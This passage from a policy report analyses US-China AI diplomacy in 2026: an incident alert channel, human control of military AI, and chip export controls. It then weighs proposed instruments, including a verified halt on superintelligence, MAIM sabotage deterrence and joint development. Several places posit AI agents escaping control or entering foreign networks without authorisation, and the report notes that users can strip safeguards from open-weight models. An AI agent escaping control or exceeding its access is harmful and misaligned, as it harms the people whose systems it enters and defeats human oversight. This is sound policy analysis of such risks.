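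Most of the details come from officials' remarks and press reports. Fudan University in Shanghai, citing The Wall Street Journal, said the governments had narrowed the topics to three risks, the first being unexpected failures or loss of control. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said after the September summit that future discussions could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

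In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added the danger of "a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary listed neither subject. An American official's list is therefore a better guide to what Washington wants to discuss than to what Beijing has accepted.

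The table shows how far the talks had gone on each danger by late November 2026.

| Danger | Public position of the two governments |
|---|---|
| AI causes a nuclear war by mistake | Agreed in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons |
| An AI system has an accident or escapes control | Agreed to set up an alert channel, with no public threshold |
| Terrorists or criminals use AI to make weapons | Named by Bessent as a possible topic, with no joint measure announced |
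| AI starts other major military action | American officials report an understanding, but China has not published one |
| One country gains a decisive advantage | Each tries to avoid falling behind, with no agreed limit on capability |
| A small group seizes power, or people gradually lose control of society | Not a named topic in these statements |

This pattern broadly fits the central hypothesis. The governments have made the most progress on accidents that neither wants, and none on limiting the capabilities that might let one defeat the other. Misuse by non-state groups should be one of the easier subjects, because both governments oppose terrorists with biological weapons. But willingness to discuss it doesn't mean they will agree on what to do, and the subject could become contentious if the talks turned to limits on open-weight models.

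### What would count as an incident?

The alert channel is meant to let either government quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly what counts as serious, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

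Experts have proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

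These two thresholds would produce very different channels. Suppose an American agent entered a Chinese government health website as OpenAI's agent entered the Australian one, where OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Washington would have to tell Beijing under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's, because nobody had suffered serious harm. But if the same agent entered a hospital's network a week later and stopped its equipment, Chinese officials would want to know why they had not been told about the first intrusion.

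A low threshold for alerts would give more warning but require governments to admit more failures. An alert might reveal that a laboratory had a new kind of agent, or that its security was poor. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well the governments protected sensitive information.

A government also cannot report an accident that it does not know about. Triolo argues that each country would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to assess the reports. Otherwise, an accident could reach the rival's networks before the responsible government had heard of it.

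Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is easier to use for an accident, because the government responsible has a reason to explain what happened, while a state that attacked deliberately would have no reason to tell the truth. Sisson thinks the message should quickly reach the countries' leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

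The next session could begin to settle these questions. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, the governments confirmed it for 27 November and were again preparing it through the trade consultations. The accounts cited here do not record whether it took place or what it produced.

Expectations were modest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He argued that cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding about close races is consistent with his argument.

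### Human involvement in military action

After returning from the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

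VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control in general but no limits on military systems. Bessent's account may still be accurate, since Xi may have accepted the principle in conversation without wanting to publish a commitment that Chinese commanders would have to interpret. But the public evidence for the agreement comes only from the US government.

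Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first phrase could cover a drone firing at a single vehicle, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments have not said publicly which operations count as major, how much human participation is enough or how anyone would check.

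These details would determine whether the understanding changed anything. If a commander only had to approve an operation at the start, drones could select hundreds of targets without further permission. If a person had to confirm every strike, both militaries would give up some of the speed that makes AI attractive to them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He also warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, so a person could be involved in every decision without exercising much judgement.

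The new understanding would cover many more decisions than the 2024 accord, but it is less firmly established. It would also be harder to keep, because both countries could gain from letting a computer choose targets in a conventional battle, while neither gains much from letting one decide to start a nuclear war.

Separately in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) argues that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic at this stage because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'. China could make a similar objection to limits on AI while it is behind the United States.

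### The contest over chips and leadership

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips in an attempt to preserve the American lead. The new rule covers chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without owning the hardware. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed shared risks.

Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint, and Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. His Chinese counterparts therefore have to discuss accidents with a minister whose staff are working to slow China's AI development. Bessent sees no contradiction, saying that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories need to stay ahead because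 this is the best defence against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models.

His argument shows how a danger that both countries face can also justify a race. AI cyberattacks could harm both the United States and China, which is a reason for an alert channel. But if Washington believes that Chinese models are part of the threat, the same attacks become a reason to deny China chips. In April, the White House had already accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs, and of removing safety protections in the process. It did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this.

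Trump's statements also combine the two positions. At APEC, he said the United States would not allow rules that "control or stifle" superintelligence. At a press conference on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. He also said at the press conference that "whoever wins SI wins", that China should get only older chips, and that American companies could not build data centres abroad.

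These statements are less inconsistent than they sound, because Trump can oppose worldwide regulation and still accept guardrails negotiated with one other leader, especially if they preserve the American lead. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of international trade, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. China has less reason than the United States to accept that arrangement permanently. Bessent says China is already buying few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to import as it tries to develop its own.

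American and Chinese officials may also disagree about whether they are in the same race. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, says that Chinese leaders see several races and care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching AGI first. A limit on capability would be hard to negotiate whether or not American officials believe this. If only American companies are trying to build AGI, China can ask the United States to slow down without offering much in return. If China has a hidden AGI programme, as some Americans suspect, its calls for human control may be an attempt to delay a competitor.

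In May, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, said there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. Six months later, the talks had begun, though the rhetoric about winning had hardly changed. Belief in a race did not prevent cooperation on accidents, but it may have determined what the governments were willing to discuss.

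### Public and expert concern

Many AI researchers share diplomats' concern about loss of control, as the surveys behind Roussel and colleagues' model showed. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than them. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

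Trump faced more immediate pressure at home. His announcement of joint guardrails followed a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which led him to replace the White House's cyber director. In the midterm elections that month, voters from both parties had opposed the unlimited growth of data centres. But many communities object to the noise and pollution, so this opposition does not measure how many Americans fear losing control of AI.

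A survey of researchers cannot show what Xi or Trump believes. Chinese leaders could take the danger seriously while their citizens stay enthusiastic about AI, and an American president could talk about safety to answer complaints about outages. Growing alarm among experts would affect the talks only if it reached the leaders of both countries.

### Trade, summits and the low cost of a hotline

The type of danger is only one possible explanation for this record. Another is that AI safety has been a bargaining chip in trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead those negotiations, jointly chaired the first AI session. The September summit also led to tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a plan for China to buy at least 20 million tonnes of American coal over two years. China might have accepted the alert channel partly to keep the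 trade talks friendly.

If China was bargaining for chips, however, it did badly. The United States kept export controls out of the September discussions and tightened them in November. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that the countries' new Board of Trade appears to exclude advanced semiconductors and AI. Chinese officials had changed the subject from runaway AI to export controls in Geneva, but in 2026 they agreed to discuss AI incidents without winning relief from those controls. Trade may have made it easier to agree to talks, but it does not explain why the governments chose incidents and human control as the topics.

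The timing of the summits explains the style of the announcements better than it explains which dangers they covered. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026, and reports in November anticipated a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Leaders who meet so frequently want something to announce each time. They can announce a dialogue in May, rename it in September and extend it to military decisions in November before anyone has settled the details. That is a good reason to discount vague promises made at summits, but the presidents could have announced almost anything, and they kept returning to the same few dangers.

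A stronger explanation for where cooperation has stopped is that a hotline requires few concessions. The two governments can exchange messages without closing a laboratory, giving up a weapon or admitting an inspector. The military understanding also requires little of them as long as nobody defines it. Neither government has accepted a limit on computing power, which would require large concessions. This explanation is compatible with the central hypothesis, because measures against accidents tend to require smaller concessions than measures that would restrict a state's military advantage. We cannot tell from the record whether the governments chose these subjects because the dangers were shared or because the remedies required few concessions.

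A hotline would have required as little of both governments in 2024, when the Geneva talks failed to establish one, so the modesty of the step cannot by itself explain the timing. By 2026, Mythos had alarmed both governments, and Trump had become interested in a dialogue that his administration had previously neglected. American officials cited Mythos as the reason before the May summit, which makes it a more convincing cause than the incidents that followed. But they might have wanted a success at the summit anyway and used Mythos as a respectable reason.

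A warning that embarrassed the government sending it would be better evidence of cooperation than another summit statement. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory into Chinese networks, officials in Washington would have to decide within hours whether to tell Beijing. An honest warning could prevent retaliation, but it would also reveal something about what the laboratory had built.

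## What kind of agreement each danger supports

A government can warn its rival about an escaped AI agent with a single message, but it could not send a message proving that it isn't secretly training a superintelligence. Agreements on these two dangers would look very different, and a government would have far more to gain by breaking the one on superintelligence.

The table matches each danger to agreements or arrangements that researchers have proposed. The matching is this report's own, since many of the proposals address several dangers.

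| Danger | Instrument | What each side gains | What each side gives up | Why it might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Incident alerts and shared safety methods | Less risk that its rival mistakes an accident for an attack | Some secrecy about its failures | To hide a failure or a new capability |
| Misuse by non-state groups | Common safeguards, shared information and limits on dangerous models | Protection from attackers who use its rival's models | Some sales, and some secrecy about how it watches users | Looser rules attract customers |
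| Loss of control | A verified halt to superintelligence | Protection from its rival's mistakes as well as its own | The benefits of stronger AI, and any lead it has | A secret project might win |
| Decisive advantage | Threatened sabotage | Its rival cannot pull far ahead | Its own chance to pull ahead | It might finish before its rival reacts |
| Decisive advantage | Joint development or shared benefits | A share of the results, whoever succeeds first | Exclusive control | The winner could keep everything |

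### Accidents: alerts and shared safety methods

Under an agreement to report AI accidents, a government that has reported one may be tempted to stay silent about the next if nobody else has noticed it. Such cheating does limited damage, because the other country is usually no worse off than it would have been without the agreement. It can be worse off if it has come to treat silence as proof that nothing has gone wrong.

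The United States and China have agreed to set up an alert channel but have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests that countries work on a common definition. They would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count and who should receive which details. Existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep private.

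Rivals can also share ways to prevent accidents. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology they protect. For example, training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers can make it safer, but also makes it more useful.

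Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety research:

- The research could make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in harmful ways.
- It could help the rival catch up with the country that is ahead.
- It could reveal other national secrets. A joint study of AI cyberattacks, for instance, might require a country to describe its own networks in detail.
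- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Why rivals might cooperate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | They can confirm claims without revealing much else | Inspectors may see other secrets, and a rival could build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols, or written safety procedures | They record what both sides already know | Countries may push for rules that favour their own companies |
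| Shared computers and software | Countries can pool costs and compare results | A partner could use them for dangerous work |
| Evaluations, or tests of AI systems | Each country can build on the other's results | Techniques that bring out a system's full abilities also help developers |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be less difficult areas for cooperation. Checking how much computing power a developer used does not make anyone's AI better. Governments can also limit what a check reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. If researchers developed verification tools in public and offered rewards for finding flaws, a rival would find it harder to hide a backdoor in them.

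The paper ranks only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits. Protocols may be safe to discuss partly because they contain nothing new. Verification could be more useful, because almost every stronger agreement depends on it.

### Misuse: common safeguards and non-proliferation

Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* is a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Kyle Chan, one of the American participants, makes three proposals:

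- Both countries would limit the help that AI models give with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. This would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model in either country.
- They would share information about people who had tried to misuse models, including examples of their requests.
- They would use an emergency channel if a group disguised an attack on one country to look as if it came from the other.

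Governments would more often cheat on these measures by neglecting them than by running a secret programme. A government might accept the common limits and then fail to enforce them against a company that earned a lot of money abroad. It might also withhold information that showed how closely it could monitor users. Neither would give it a decisive advantage over its rival, so the agreement could survive some cheating.

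Controls on nuclear weapons only partly suit AI. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor, says that nuclear non-proliferation depends on controls over scarce materials, governments' duty to police their own institutions and companies, and a consensus that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. The duty and the consensus could carry over to AI, but anyone can copy a model, so there is no equivalent of scarce uranium. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings adds that work on computers and in biological laboratories doesn't need the large, distinctive sites that make other weapons easier to monitor. He suggests screening people who want to use advanced DNA-making tools, which would control a physical step that an attacker still has to take.

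Open-weight models are the biggest obstacle to Chan's first two proposals. Once someone downloads one, its developer cannot refuse or record that person's requests, and users can remove many safeguards with a little extra training. Companies in both countries have released such models, including DeepSeek-R1 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from the United States.

An effective rule would have to apply before a model is released, because nobody can recall it afterwards. The two governments could agree to test models for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and to withhold any that failed the tests. A wider ban on open release would be harder to negotiate. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, wants cooperation to target clearly defined high-risk uses and warns that broad limits on the spread of AI could hold back poorer countries.

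Even a rule that both the United States and China obeyed would not be enough for long if developers elsewhere released equally capable models. Zheng therefore sees cooperation between them as a first step towards a wider agreement. In the meantime, biosecurity would have to provide the protection that safeguards on models could not.

### Loss of control: a verified halt to superintelligence

To prevent loss of control, governments would have to restrict their own most capable developers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2023 draft, proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed principles from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine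 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, possibly for decades.

The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computers perform during training. It has five main limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods.
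- Further training of models that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Governments must ban research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, including work on more efficient AI chips.

People could continue to use existing models, and companies could develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But the limit on new training is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the computation the limit allows, and training gpt-oss-120B took about five times.

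The limit on unmonitored chips makes the limits on training easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At half speed, which is more realistic, those times would double. Someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore train a modest model quickly but would need years to break the main limit.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection, which is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, it would have fallen by a factor of 27, so a cluster that now needs four years to train a model could train an equally capable one in less than two months. A single breakthrough might have a similar effect without warning. The transformer, the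 design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

Inspectors would have to monitor people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Other countries could offer whistleblowers asylum. These measures would be intrusive in any country, and a government could misuse them to watch its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider an uncontrolled race more likely to end in tyranny.

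The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council in charge of the agreement. Each could veto the council's decisions, which might make the arrangement acceptable to both. But the council would have to approve every surprise inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would alarm the other country without proving anything. The draft partly compensates for this by letting both governments use their own intelligence services and giving them all the information the inspectors collect.

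Each country would gain protection from its rival's mistakes, but the United States would give up its lead. Both would lose some of the medical and economic benefits of more capable AI, and inspectors might learn industrial or military secrets. An agreement between only these two countries would also be temporary. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the leading developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want to deny AI chips to countries that refuse to join, then use sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures to disrupt any attempt to build superintelligence.

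### Could a hidden defector win?

A government might sign the agreement, wait for its rival to stop, and continue its own work in secret. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to notice a project that used many researchers and chips, but are less confident that the services would notice a small team trying a new approach on ordinary computers. They admit leaders who suspected such a project might have to choose between tolerating the risk and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

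How long a secret project takes matters as much as how easily spies can detect it. Suppose spies have a 30% chance of finding a project each year. A four-year project would then have a 76% chance of being discovered before it finished, compared with 30% for a one-year project. Restricting research and keeping unmonitored clusters small could therefore make inspections much more effective by slowing secret projects down, even if the inspectors became no more skilled.

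The objection also assumes that the defector could control what it built. A government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would gain nothing by cheating, but it might still fear that a more confident rival would cheat.

Discovery would not necessarily end the project either. Sanctions might stop a small country, but neither the United States nor China could easily force the other to comply. Other states could punish the cheat by leaving the agreement, but that would only restart the race, and by then the cheat might be ahead. Scher and colleagues accept another risk by allowing existing data centres to remain, because a government that openly broke the agreement could move quickly. If everyone had dismantled their chips and chip factories, that government might need a decade or more to rebuild.

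The draft also depends on an early start. If developers trained systems that could automate much of AI research before the agreement began, inspectors would have to control how people used those systems as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. Governments that waited for conclusive evidence of danger might need a stricter agreement than the one they had rejected.

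### Decisive advantage: deterrence by sabotage

Governments that cannot agree to a halt might still prevent each other from gaining dominance through AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to gain such dominance. They compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or corrupting a model and escalate to destroying data centres or chip supplies. Precedents for such sabotage include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

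MAIM could address both loss of control and decisive advantage, since a state has reason to stop a rival's project whether it fears the rival or the AI system. It also requires less trust than a halt, because a government that can see dangerous work and disrupt it does not need to believe its rival's promises. But each government has to accept that its own projects will remain vulnerable to the same disruption.

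In practice, a halt and MAIM have a lot in common. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares MAIM with a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted countries in a moratorium to be willing to bomb an illegal data centre. Both plans assume that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. A moratorium agreement would establish in advance what counts as dangerous and who may respond, whereas each state would decide for itself under the simplest form of MAIM.

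In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, using the example of an American project that China wants to stop. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China expects this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. If it causes such a delay, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these figures gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works in this case. They are one researcher's judgements, but they show how deterrence can be unreliable even when the argument for it is plausible.

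Critics question several parts of the plan:

- *Detection*: AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it hard to observe each other's progress reliably. They might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.
- *Speed*: David Abecassis of MIRI thinks AI systems that carry out AI research could produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react.
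- *Incentives*: Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or its rival sabotages it. It might therefore take the chance.

Peter Wildeford is sceptical too, as the title of *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* makes clear.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that under most forecasts, states would have months or years to respond after AI takes over AI research. They see that point as a useful threshold for sabotage, but they don't think deterrence needs a precise one. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, and other states have still avoided testing the limit.

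Their answer to Rehman is that a state that races stands to lose more than its project. It would have to spend heavily on protection, and its rivals could use increasingly severe measures against it. To see why these extra losses matter, suppose victory is worth 1, stopping is worth 0 and sabotage succeeds 90% of the time. If a sabotaged racer loses only its project, racing is still better than stopping. Racing becomes worse only if a failed attempt brings further losses of more than about 0.11. Rivals could impose losses that large, but the response that makes deterrence credible may also start a war.

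Better protection for AI projects could make MAIM more dangerous. If developers could defend their projects against cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, *Against racing to AGI* warns, rivals might have only missiles left to stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to strengthen their defences in ways that look like preparation for a race. They say the risk of conflict comes from superintelligence itself, and that MAIM would give states clearer warnings and more options short of war. This is a good argument for communication and inspections but a less convincing one for threats, because a state that wrongly believes it has seen a bid for dominance may attack anyway.

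Some RAND analysts would rather make defeat less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience and want to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. A country that can withstand an AI-enabled attack has less reason to strike first when it falls behind. But an escaped superintelligence could still harm a resilient country, so this approach protects against one-sided harm much more than against shared harm.

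### Joint development and shared benefits

Tan's proposal that the winner of an AI race share the prize would also make a decisive advantage less frightening. In the worked example where a disaster is ten times as bad as victory is good, a state facing a one-sided loss of 5 needs 69% confidence before it can safely pause. A credible promise to share that removed this loss would lower the required confidence to 27%.

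The winner would still have to keep its promise. To make this more likely, Delaney suggests the United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a system without this rule. American leaders might not want to accept this restriction, and Chinese leaders would need a way to verify it. The plan would also fail if nobody could control the system.

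A joint project would avoid some of these problems, because each country could see the work and neither would have to wait for the other to share it. But both would have to give up their separate projects, because otherwise each could use at home what it learned in the joint laboratory. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that ITER, a fusion experiment that includes several rival powers, is nine years behind schedule, and that private companies may overtake it. A joint AI laboratory would face the same risk unless governments also restricted its competitors.

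Joint development does not by itself make superintelligence safe, because the partners could cooperate perfectly and still lose control of what they built. Scher and colleagues would allow a project under global monitoring only after researchers had shown for years that they could solve the problem of control. A halt before the joint project would provide time for this research, and the joint project would reassure both countries that neither would race for sole control when the halt ended.

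### Export controls and other conflicts between instruments

American export controls on advanced chips may reduce the chance that China gains a decisive advantage, but they also give Chinese leaders reason to see a proposed halt as another way to keep their country behind. Bucknall and colleagues say the controls have already affected cooperation on AI between the two governments.

American critics at the National Institute for Public Policy worry instead that China benefits if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. They also doubt that inspectors can count and limit AI as they can missiles, because AI is a general-purpose technology. The chip limits in MIRI's draft are meant to give inspectors something they can count, but inspectors would still have to work out what people were doing with the chips.

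Export controls have mixed effects on verification. Inspectors can track new chips more easily as long as a few companies make nearly all of them, and the controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy. But the controls also encourage China to build its own supply chain and give smugglers a reason to hide chips. A government that has spent years helping its companies avoid American restrictions might be unwilling to reveal where the chips went.

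MIRI's draft would apply chip controls to countries outside the agreement instead of to China, so China could buy more chips if it joined and let inspectors monitor their use. This would reward cooperation, but the United States and China would have to decide who moved first. If the United States lifted its controls before inspections began, China could use the chips to catch up. If China admitted inspectors first, it would reveal its weaknesses and might receive nothing in return. They could exchange smaller concessions, such as a shipment of chips for access to one data centre, but each exchange would take time.

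Sabotage conflicts with several other instruments. Strong security would stop terrorists from stealing a dangerous model, but Delaney says that supporters of MAIM should not want data centres to have the highest level of protection, because rivals need to be able to see and disrupt the work. Inspectors who learned the layout of a data centre would also learn how to attack it. If two governments regularly sabotaged each other's laboratories, neither could easily believe a message calling the latest failure an accident.

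### From easy agreements to hard ones

Many researchers hope that small agreements will lead to larger ones. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and building up to a full halt. Qi recommends limited projects so that officials can get used to working together. Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats of sabotage to lead rivals towards inspections, because each would want a clearer view of the other's work.

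The Cold War provides some support for this hope. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways to measure nuclear explosions. It helped the two governments make progress on arms control by giving them methods that a later agreement could use. But an easy agreement can also take the place of a harder one. The 1963 test ban removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban, while weapons programmes continued testing underground.

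An agreement on misuse could make a later agreement on superintelligence easier or harder to reach. Zheng thinks cooperation against terrorists is relatively easy because it does not require either country to limit its own AI development. For the same reason, its success would be weak evidence that either country would accept such limits. The officials involved might come to trust each other, and joint tests of dangerous models might be useful in later negotiations. But leaders might feel less pressure to discuss superintelligence if they could cite the agreement as proof that they were managing AI.

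Gradual progress also takes time that governments may not have. If the computation needed for a given capability continued to fall by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 during five years of confidence-building, and inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters than they would today. Easy agreements are more likely to help with hard ones if governments use them to develop the tools that a halt would require.

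Joint research on verification fits this description best. It would not commit either country to a halt, and Delaney recommends it both to people who favour MAIM and to those who want the United States to race. The two governments could begin by monitoring a few chips in one data centre in each country, while experts from both sides tried to deceive the equipment. If the experts succeeded, the governments would know that they could not yet rely on the equipment, and neither would have given up its lead.
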